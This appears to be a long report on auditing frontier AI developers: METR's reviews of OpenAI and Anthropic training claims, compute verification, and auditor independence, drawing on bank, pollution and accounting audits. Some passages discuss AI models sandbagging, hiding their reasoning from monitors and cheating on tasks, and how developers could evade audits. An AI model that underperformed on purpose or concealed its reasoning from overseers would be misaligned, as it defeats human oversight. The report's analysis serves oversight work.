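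The gap is smaller relative to headcount. JPMorgan had about 260,000 employees in 2012, or roughly 2,400 for each of the 110 examiners and other agency staff. At that ratio, six people would be enough for a company of about 14,000, and Anthropic is probably smaller. But headcount is a poor measure of activity at a company where hundreds of AI agents can work on a single project.

Six people can do a well-defined audit by sampling. If checking one record takes two hours, the 299 checks in the earlier example take about 600 hours, or two and a half weeks for the team, however many records there are. Krell's objection applies more to open-ended work, such as looking for a problem nobody has described. JPMorgan's examiners had a far larger team and still missed the losing trades, partly because none of them sat in the office that made the trades.

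Automatic notice of new training runs would help a small team decide where to look. With 100,000 chips of the kind in the compute accounting example, a developer could fit at most about 130 runs of 10^25 FLOP into a year at 40 percent utilisation, even if it used the chips for nothing else. A team of six could look at each of these runs. If the developer had to give notice of runs as small as 10^24 FLOP, there could be up to 1,300 a year, or 25 a week, and the team could look at most of them only briefly.

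The scheduler, rather than a manager, should send the notice, and it should add up all the jobs in a project, because otherwise an engineer could stay below the limit by splitting a run. The notice should arrive before the run starts so that the observers can check that the developer has lodged the hash commitments, which they cannot do properly once training is under way. Developers may object that planned runs are among their most valuable secrets, so the notice could give only the expected compute, the starting checkpoint and the data manifest's fingerprint.

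### Information the observers may not see

Model architecture is a model's design, including how its weights are arranged and how many of them it uses for each token. Anthropic has a commercial reason to keep this secret. But a person familiar with earlier dealings between evaluators and AI companies told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. For instance, a model designed to do more of its reasoning in numbers rather than readable text would be harder to monitor.

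The exclusion also hinders several checks on training. An auditor needs the number of weights used per token to apply the model-based compute formula, and needs the model's code to replay training. If METR sees no architecture at all, it can still count chip-hours, but it cannot use the formula to check that count.

Anthropic could solve much of this without handing over the design. It could disclose only the number of active weights, or let an evaluator run an agreed program on a company machine and leave with only the total. It could also give the full design to a second, smaller team that agreed not to work for a competitor for some years. Each option would require METR to trust either the program's inputs or the second team.

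The exclusion of customer data matters more for a claim such as "we never trained on user chats". If the evaluators cannot open the chat store, they cannot trace data copied from it. They may not even be allowed to read a suspicious training file, since it could contain customer data.

An auditor could partly get around this by writing some of the chats itself. Over several months, the auditor would open ordinary accounts that the developer could not identify and put a distinctive sentence in each of 299 conversations. Later, the auditor would search the training data for those sentences, without anyone having to read a customer's data. If the developer had trained on a randomly chosen 1 percent of all chats, the search would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the sentences. The test would fail if a helper model had rewritten the chats before training, or if the developer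 had trained only on chats from a group of customers that did not include the auditor's accounts.

### Secrecy, rotation and independence

Companies have some reason to worry about leaks. In two security incidents earlier in 2026, attackers stole a METR key for using publicly available models and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) describes safeguards such as restricting logins to approved devices and letting researchers see transcripts only from models they are permitted to access. Restricting access this way is sensible, but an auditor should make sure that at least one person can see all the evidence for each conclusion. Otherwise nobody may notice that two records disagree.

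Another measure under discussion would stop people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would reduce the risk of leaks, but it would also require more experts, who are scarce, and make it harder for them to notice when one company's practice is unusual. METR's earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which led to the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), shows the value of an organisation that can compare several developers. Restricting individuals, with a waiting period before they move to a competitor, would do less damage than restricting the whole organisation.

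Observers who stay for years learn where to look, but they also make friends with the people they observe. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is already too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR's staff would probably have to withdraw under the independence rules for accountants, who generally have a conflict of interest if they have lived with or dated someone they are auditing.

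METR says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. It is funded by donations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Disclosure helps readers judge a report, but it does not make an observer who is friendly with the company ask harder questions. Bank regulators go further. The OCC normally replaces the examiner in charge of a large bank every five years, and US law makes senior examiners wait a year after leaving the agency before taking a job at a bank they recently supervised.

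Five years is probably too long in AI, where a developer's methods can change completely within a year. An auditor could replace two of six observers each year, so nobody stays more than three years and four people always know the company. The contract could also ban observers from joining the developer for a year after they leave. This would be a sacrifice for some, since few other employers need their skills, so the evaluator might have to compensate them.

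### Access that the company can withdraw

Gyges's other main objection is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. That possibility can affect a report even if Anthropic never mentions it. METR and Redwood stood by their findings about the Hugging Face incident and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But according to Reuters, they also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They said they had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions and edits to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access.

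Anthropic would face some criticism for ending the arrangement, since it has promoted embedded evaluation in public and METR could announce that it had lost access. Reduced access would be harder to notice, for example if the company stopped inviting observers to planning meetings or answered their questions a month late. Observers should therefore log every request, with the dates it was made and answered, and publish how many the company refused or delayed.

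A contract could also set a fixed term, require several months' notice before either side ends it, and let the evaluators publish a final report. If Anthropic wrote these terms into its published safety framework, California's Attorney General could seek a penalty if the company broke them, at least until it changed the framework.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) listed embedded evaluators among five principles for federal legislation. A law could stop developers from choosing when the observers leave. To give observers powers like those of bank examiners, Congress would also have to grant them the right to demand documents, and it would have to name an agency that could act on what they found.

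## METR's reviews of training claims at OpenAI and Anthropic

METR had spent more than a year reviewing what OpenAI and Anthropic said about their models before six of its staff got employee-like access to Anthropic. The reviews relied mostly on company documents, written answers and interviews. Several depended on claims about training that METR could not fully test on the finished model.

### The assurances METR asked for

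In summer 2025, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. METR used an AI system to check GPT-5's reasoning, the text the model writes for itself before it answers, for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose. That text would be poor evidence if OpenAI had trained the model to make its reasoning look harmless.

METR also sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm. An assurance here is a written statement by the developer. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test and monitoring results were not misleading. METR also had a partial check of its own, because the AI reader caught GPT-5 cheating in many cases. That would be a little surprising if training had taught the model to hide such behavior.

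METR used a similar checklist with Anthropic later in 2025, and printed it in full in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic's report argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. The checklist had ten main assumptions, and these parts of it concerned training:

| What METR asked Anthropic to confirm | Records that could test it |
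|---|---|
| No training aimed to silently reduce the model's ability to act autonomously or do AI research | Task sets and scoring rules from every stage; tests of checkpoints before and after each stage |
| The model's reasoning came from pretraining and from reinforcement learning that scored only outcomes | The graders' code and instructions |
| No grader penalised the model for reasoning about deception, cheating or other misbehaviour | The graders' instructions and a sample of scores |
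| Nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose at any point in training, and monitoring should have caught it | Saved checkpoints and monitoring logs |

The records in the second column are suggestions for an auditor. METR does not list any of them among the internal material it received, which included the unredacted risk report, an internal review of it and sample data from earlier tests. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers, so readers know the questions but not most of the replies.

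### How a follow-up question corrected an answer

METR asked Anthropic to let its employees see the completed checklist, which would give them a chance to notice a false answer. It also asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. These safeguards conflict, because anyone who has read the company's answers can no longer give an independent account. It would be better to hold the interviews before circulating the answers.

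Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR had managed to interview only one person by the time it published, and that person's account did not differ substantially from the company's.

Asking Anthropic for more detail was more productive. The company had first indicated that training put only negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked how much pressure there was, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that it may not have been negligible. Anthropic revised parts of its risk report and later published information about the problem alongside a newer model, Haiku 4.5.

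METR does not say why the first answer was wrong. If the people who wrote it believed it, their colleagues may have believed it too, and more interviews might only have repeated the mistake. The graders' code and instructions would have been better evidence.

The correction affected one of the report's main arguments, that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought that a model under such pressure could learn to leave its bad motives out of its reasoning, and listed this as one of three significant disagreements. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

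METR also asked how Anthropic had calculated the growth in effective compute between models. Effective compute is the amount of computation a model would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. Anthropic explained its method in stages, but METR could not directly verify the estimates. Anthropic then redacted them from the public report, so readers had to rely on METR's account of them. The estimates and some details about Opus 4.1 were the only redactions that METR considered material to its assessment.

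Both 2025 reviews fit level 1 of the four assurance levels described earlier, where the auditor takes most of the developer's claims on trust. METR acknowledged at the time that its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

### A conclusion METR accepted on other evidence

Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. In May, METR agreed with this conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it.

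Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because it had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options, and unhelpfully framed questions. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no", whereas an auditor would normally count a missing item against the claim. METR also objected that the argument did not account for the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research well before it could automate all of it.

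METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own evaluations and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. An auditor giving an opinion on the day of release would not have had all of this evidence.

METR published separate reviews of the original and revised versions of the report, as METR (2026) had done in March with a sabotage report on the same model. Having both reviews lets readers see what the company had to fix. In the 2025 review, METR and Anthropic revised their documents in parallel, and readers learn only that an earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and the final version listed three.

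The February report also relied heavily on internal evidence that Anthropic did not publish, such as its monitoring for signs of faster progress. METR saw some of this evidence but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. This review also fits level 1, and it shows that even at that level an auditor can reject a developer's argument, because finding a flaw in reasoning takes less access than confirming the facts.

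### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

In its next risk report, in August 2026, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had crossed its line for accelerating research, according to *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez). *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the line has two parts. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work, and the speed-up must plausibly come from AI automating research, not from faster growth in compute or other inputs. Whether Anthropic had crossed the line could therefore depend on how fast training compute had grown.

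METR's staff studied Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October. They asked whether progress had sped up, how much of any speed-up was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop progress from speeding up further. The blog thezvi quotes METR's report at length, and those quotations describe the data. The last column below lists what METR apparently had to accept without checking it separately.

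| Question | Evidence from Anthropic | Taken on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Had progress sped up? | Test scores for internal models, with sample tasks and answers | Anthropic ran the tests consistently and supplied all the scores |
| Did compute cause it? | Training compute figures for many areas; data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and utilisation | The figures covered all the relevant training |
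| Did AI cause it? | Staff surveys, headcount, amounts of code, spending on AI agents, and documents on research by AI | The records were accurate, and staff could judge how much AI helped them |
| Could anything slow it? | Data on the efficiency of algorithms, and forecasts for a future model | Nothing that Anthropic withheld would change the answer |

METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, though the agreed scope excluded particularly sensitive topics. If a fifth of the relevant employees knew that an answer was wrong, 15 interviews with randomly chosen employees would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them, compared with 20 percent for the single interview in 2025. The actual chance could differ because METR's interviewees were not a random sample.

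In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive. Two of its researchers met with METR often, collected much of the data and did some of the analysis. METR probably could not have finished the review in 11 weeks without them, but they worked for the company it was reviewing.

Even so, METR had far better access than in another review it published that October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. METR thus published a level 1 review of one section of the report and a much deeper review of another within 16 days. Readers who know only that METR reviewed the report could easily confuse the two.

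### The estimate of 1.9 times

To measure progress, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR estimated that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic had published its own estimate of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Outsiders cannot test these models, and METR's summary of the data it received mentions their scores but not access to the models.

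Public data provide a partial check. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, that Anthropic's released models also show a roughly twofold increase in pace from late 2025 on the ordinary public index. But the data are sparse, and thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos rather than a lasting change of pace.

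The ratio also depends on the earlier rate. METR warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report. If the normal rate in the example were 12 points a year instead of 10, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. The index also focuses on tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR judged overall that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a true factor of 1.3 or 3.

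METR also compared the August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR has published few other findings that test a company's public statement so directly. In its companion review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

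### Ruling out faster growth in compute

METR said it was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* reports that Anthropic redacted the breakdown of progress between compute, data and algorithms, so readers cannot follow METR's full reasoning.

Steady growth in compute can explain steady progress, but compute can explain faster progress only if it grew faster than before. Suppose each doubling of compute adds 5 points to the index, and compute used to double every year. Compute then supplied 5 of the 10 points gained each year, and better algorithms and data supplied the rest. For compute alone to raise the yearly gain to 19 points, it would have to supply 14 of them. That takes 2.8 doublings a year, or roughly sevenfold growth instead of twofold.

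An auditor can rule out such a large change without exact figures. A developer that understated its compute by the same 30 percent every year would still report the correct growth rate. To hide sevenfold growth behind a reported doubling, it would have to leave out about 70 percent of its compute by the end of the first year. METR's finding is therefore less sensitive to reporting errors than a claim that a model's training compute is just below 10^26 FLOP.

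An omission that grows over time is a bigger problem. If Anthropic had started using much more compute to generate training text with older models, and had not counted it, its figures would understate the growth in compute. METR's summary of the data mentions compute figures for many areas, but no scheduler logs, cloud bills or chip inventories that could reveal such an omission. METR therefore seems to have tested what the compute figures implied, but accepted Anthropic's word that they were complete.

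Even if total compute grew steadily, a change in how Anthropic used it could matter. Nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have benefited late from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. The pace of OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and AI agents were not yet good enough to be the cause. METR had data on reinforcement learning and on compute by area, so unlike outsiders, it was in a position to examine this explanation.

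METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. According to Rodriguez, METR thought that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted. OpenAI's earlier speed-up weakens that argument, because it also lasted after a single change of method. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

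In informal staff polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence because respondents had given their answers little thought, and because a researcher who writes code faster may still have to wait for chips to run the experiment.

The assessment comes closest to level 2 on Brundage and colleagues' scale. Assurance at that level depends on the assumptions that samples are representative and that the developer is not actively deceptive, as does METR's finding about compute. METR's finding that nothing was likely to hold back progress over the next 12 months was weaker still. Its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and METR said it was not confident in the result.

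### The redactions and Anthropic's defence

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's report, which originally ran to about 100 pages. Readers can't weigh that evidence for themselves or compare it properly with other sources. METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR concluded that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal for such an important question.

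McCandlish, whose statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would expose commercially sensitive information and could help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He also said METR had been completely free to form its own conclusions, that many of them matched his, and that this work was separate from the embedded evaluators.

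This defence is stronger for a description of a new training method, which could clearly help a competitor, than for growth rates in total training compute. A competitor seems unlikely to gain much from learning that compute had grown at about the same rate before and after October 2025. Anthropic could perhaps have let METR publish those two growth rates while withholding the amounts and the split between areas.

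METR disclosed more about how much was missing than it had in its pilot with four companies earlier that year. In the pilot, METR noted redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it let companies withdraw without anyone announcing it. Readers of the pilot report therefore could not assume that it was complete just because it noted no redactions.

Some data about training runs have since become public. In November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, and Kaplan responded in December with Anthropic's own curve. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. Anyone can repeat that calculation from the published points, but outsiders can't check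 the points themselves because OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own codebase.

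## Choosing, paying and supervising the auditor

Anthropic chose METR and decided what METR could see, but did not pay it, because METR takes no fees from AI companies. In most other industries, companies hire and pay their own auditors. This gives auditors a reason to be lenient, since a company that dislikes a report can hire someone else the next year.

Auditors can become lenient toward the companies that pay them even if nobody offers a bribe. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, gives the example of the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans. If an analyst thought a package didn't deserve the top rating, the bank took it to a more compliant agency. Brundage and colleagues point out that AI evaluators also need access to a developer's next model, which can tempt them to soften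 their findings even when the developer pays them nothing.

Leniency is hard to detect in a single report. A lenient auditor might readily accept that a stopped run "failed", or agree to audit only a small product. If many auditors are lenient, their figures may cluster just inside a legal limit, as researchers found in Gujarat, India.

### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire auditors, who visit three times a year to measure pollution. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for a false report. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the work cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

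Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. From 473 plants, they randomly selected 233 and changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
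- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how well their readings matched the repeat checks.

The other 240 plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the trial, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors that this could happen.

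| | Plant chose the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

At plants that chose their auditor, the auditors reported 93 percent of dust readings as legal, while repeat checks found 59 percent over the limit. The auditors' readings bunched just under the limit, and the repeat readings did not bunch in the same way. This difference is evidence that auditors were lying, because if plants were running their filters just hard enough to stay legal, both sets of readings should have bunched.

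The new system changed how individual audit firms reported, rather than simply attracting more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal when the plant had not chosen them.

The plants with assigned auditors also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives this as a 28 percent reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The average effect also depends on a few very high readings, and capping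 the top 1 percent of all readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

The researchers made the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay would have done much without the repeat checks, because auditors could have kept the extra money and still skipped the measurements. They estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and, more tentatively, brought benefits of $7,300. In 2015, Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide. Software now picks the auditor, and the plant pays a fixed fee.

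### Which features would work for AI

Repeat checks should be easier for compute than for factory emissions. Emissions change from day to day, but a log with a fingerprint does not, so a second auditor who adds up the same chip-hours should get the same total. The second auditor could also replay the same training segments or reread the same sampled files. Judgements, such as whether a grader's instructions taught a model to hide its reasoning, are harder to check this way. Paying auditors to agree with each other on such questions might teach them to give the expected answer.

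The small number of AI companies is a bigger problem. The Gujarat trial had hundreds of plants and, in its second year, 34 audit firms. The White House Accord covers six companies, and only a few organisations could audit them. Repeating a fifth of the audits would mean rechecking about one company a year. It would be better to repeat a fifth of the tests within every audit, or about 60 of the 299 sampled files in the earlier example. If the first auditor had wrongly passed 5 percent of the files, the second auditor would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of those errors.

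Random assignment could stop a developer from shopping for a lenient auditor, even with only three or four candidates. But each assignment should probably last longer than a year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, and an AI developer's training records are at least as complicated as financial books.

A regulator could look for reported compute figures bunched just below the 10^26 FLOP threshold, but there may be too few models to show a pattern. Bunching could also come from developers who honestly plan their runs to stay under the threshold. Someone would have to recalculate the figures independently to tell honest planning from false reporting.

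The penalties may be the hardest part to copy. Gujarat's regulator could have a plant's electricity cut off, so an honest report could do serious harm to a heavily polluting plant's business. The accord has no penalties. Even in Gujarat, roughly three in ten plants submitted no audit in a given year under either system, and better incentives for auditors can't help with plants that aren't audited.

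### The confirmation missing at Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of the cash in its accounts probably did not exist. It had claimed that trustees were holding the money in Asian banks. The accounting firm EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for years.

The Financial Times reported that between 2016 and 2018 EY, Wirecard's auditor, did not directly ask OCBC, a bank in Singapore, whether it held money for Wirecard. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. Wirecard later said that the money was at two banks in the Philippines. In June 2020, both banks said that the documents showing this were false and that Wirecard was not a client.

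To verify a developer's compute use, the auditor needs confirmation from the company that runs the data centre. The auditor should find that company's contact details independently and have the reply sent directly to the auditor. A cloud usage report that the developer has downloaded and passed on is not enough, nor is confirmation from a reseller that rents chips on the developer's behalf.

Wirecard wanted to overstate its cash, but a developer near a threshold would want to understate its compute. The auditor should therefore ask each cloud company to list every account that belongs to the developer, its subsidiaries or its resellers, with the chip-hours for each type of chip, rather than just confirm or deny a total as a bank does with a balance. Suppose the developer's copies of its bills add up to 56 million chip-hours and the cloud companies' replies add up to 75 million. On chips that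 can do 10^15 FLOP per second, at 60 percent utilisation, the missing 19 million chip-hours could supply a run of about 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

The auditor should also write to cloud companies that the developer did not name, since a developer hiding a run would most likely use one of those. For chips the developer owns, the auditor can ask the chipmaker and the electricity supplier. Google runs its own cloud and designs many of its own chips, so the auditor would have to ask the firms that manufacture them.

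### What inspections of audit firms find

After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, the US created the PCAOB to oversee the auditors of public companies. Its inspectors examine finished audits and judge whether the auditor had enough evidence at the time to support its opinion. A missing bank confirmation, for example, could leave the auditor with too little. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports the latest results, published in August 2026. The table shows the percentage of inspected audits in which the auditor had too little evidence.

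| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| These four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

A deficiency means the auditor had not done enough to support the opinion, not that the company's accounts were wrong. The rates don't describe audits in general, because the PCAOB picks most of the audits it inspects for their risk. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) adds that the findings are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm. The rate is much higher for brokerage audits, with inspectors finding faults in 66 percent of those they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

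CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) doubts that better auditing fully explains the latest improvement in the four largest firms' inspection results, though it puts the odds that the improvement was due to chance at 1 in 14,000. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Audit firms can also privately challenge draft findings, which the board can remove before publication. EY credits its own improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better auditing and how much from more lenient oversight.

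The PCAOB also brought fewer disciplinary actions in 2025, 37 compared with 51 the year before, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). A similar body for AI could make an unannounced drop in enforcement easier to notice by publishing how many findings its inspectors proposed and how many its board removed.

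### Five ways to choose and pay an AI auditor

Under the accord, companies choose their own auditors. METR, a non-profit that takes no fees, offers an alternative. Brundage and colleagues list several ways to fund auditors without direct payments from the audited company, including a regulator-run fund and an industry levy. They also want a public "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The non-profit Fathom has proposed that governments license private organisations to check developers, as have Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic in a separate proposal. The EU's AI Act already allows government staff to evaluate models.

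| Model | Speed | Expertise | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company selects the auditor | Fast; the auditors are due by 31 December 2026 | Good, if the company wants a demanding auditor | Weak, because the company can replace the auditor |
| Non-profit that takes no fees | Fast for a few companies | High, but in short supply | No fees to lose, but access can end |
| Central fund | Slow; needs a law or an agreement among companies | The same auditors as now | Strong if the fund also assigns the auditor |
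| Government staff | Slow, because governments must recruit specialists | Varies greatly between countries | Free of the company, but open to political pressure |
| Licensed auditors under a public body | Slow; needs a law, standards and inspectors | Could grow as demand grows | Depends on who picks the auditor and how firm the overseer is |

The accord's approach is the only one that could cover all six companies within weeks. The companies could make it more independent without waiting for a law. The board committee, rather than managers, could choose the auditor and sign a three-year contract that the company cannot cancel because of a finding. The company could put the whole fee into an account it doesn't control. Auditors of different companies could repeat a fifth of each other's tests.

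Even so, they might depend too heavily on a few clients. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees. An auditor that worked only for the six signatories and charged them equally would get about 17 percent of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that lead auditors hold no direct shares in a company they audit. That would rule out some of the best-qualified people, many of whom own shares in AI companies.

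METR doesn't accept donations from employees of leading AI developers. It has a small contract with the European AI Office. It also uses AI companies' models for free, and the companies could presumably withdraw that access. Barnes, who founded METR, writes that it has to compete with AI companies for staff because the companies' safety arguments are increasingly complex. Donors therefore have to help pay for people the companies also want to hire. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on safety evaluations of leading AI systems at specialised non-profits and government institutes.

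The case for a central fund is that small evaluators are especially vulnerable to dependence on the companies they assess, as Koivula and Tlaie argue in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025). They point to Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which began when more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect steam boilers after a fatal explosion in 1865. The PCAOB also uses a kind of central fund, to which public companies and brokers pay fees that now total $306 million a year, according to Canadian Accountant. A 0.1 percent levy on a developer's annual revenue of $10 billion would raise $10 million a year, enough for several audits at the level Brundage and colleagues recommend for leading developers.

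Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers could pay for audits, since they lose money if an auditor underestimates a risk. That could work well for risks that lead to insurance claims, but an insurer may not care whether a model took slightly more or less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

Government staff do not need a company's approval to keep their jobs. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its US counterpart has far less. But more government auditors may achieve little if their agency rarely acts on what they find. In a second part of the Gujarat experiment, the researchers roughly doubled government inspections, from two to four per plant each year. Inspectors cited more violations, but *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that a preliminary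 analysis found no significant fall in pollution. The researchers think this was because several steps still separated an inspection from a penalty.

Scholl objects to licensed auditors because they would compete on speed and cost. The credit rating agencies also had government approval, but the penalties for bad ratings came late and never threatened the agencies' survival. This objection is strongest if developers can choose among the licensed firms. If the public body assigned the auditor and set the fee, a firm could not win clients by being lenient. That would not answer Scholl's other objection, that politics will influence the standards and the tests, and recent events at the PCAOB suggest this is a real risk.

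The best long-term arrangement would probably be for a public body to assign licensed auditors, pay them through a levy and have others repeat part of their work. This comes closest to what worked in Gujarat, but it needs a law, enough auditors and some protection from political interference.

### What an internal audit team can do

The accord also requires each company to have an internal team that checks its safety controls. This team can do some things that outsiders currently cannot. It can open the chat store and read a model's design, neither of which METR is allowed to do at Anthropic. It can also compare the scheduler logs with the chip inventory every day and notice missing records while the engineers still remember what happened.

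Internal auditors work for the company they are checking. Managers may control their pay and promotion, and the company decides whether to publish their findings. Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal audit independent enough to provide credible assurance by itself. Internal auditors who warn outsiders may also risk being fired. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this.

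The team's head should report to the board committee, and the chief executive should need the committee's consent to dismiss that person. Under the accord, the team should also make sure that the problems it finds get fixed. If its members design the fixes, they will later be checking their own work, so it would be better to leave the fixes to the engineers.

An outside auditor can save time by using the internal team's work, but should first repeat a random sample of it. If the auditor repeats 59 of the team's tests and finds no errors, that is good evidence that fewer than 5 percent of the tests are wrong. The auditor also needs an independent list of what the internal team should have tested, in case a manager never told the team about a training run.

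## What nuclear inspectors have concluded from operating records

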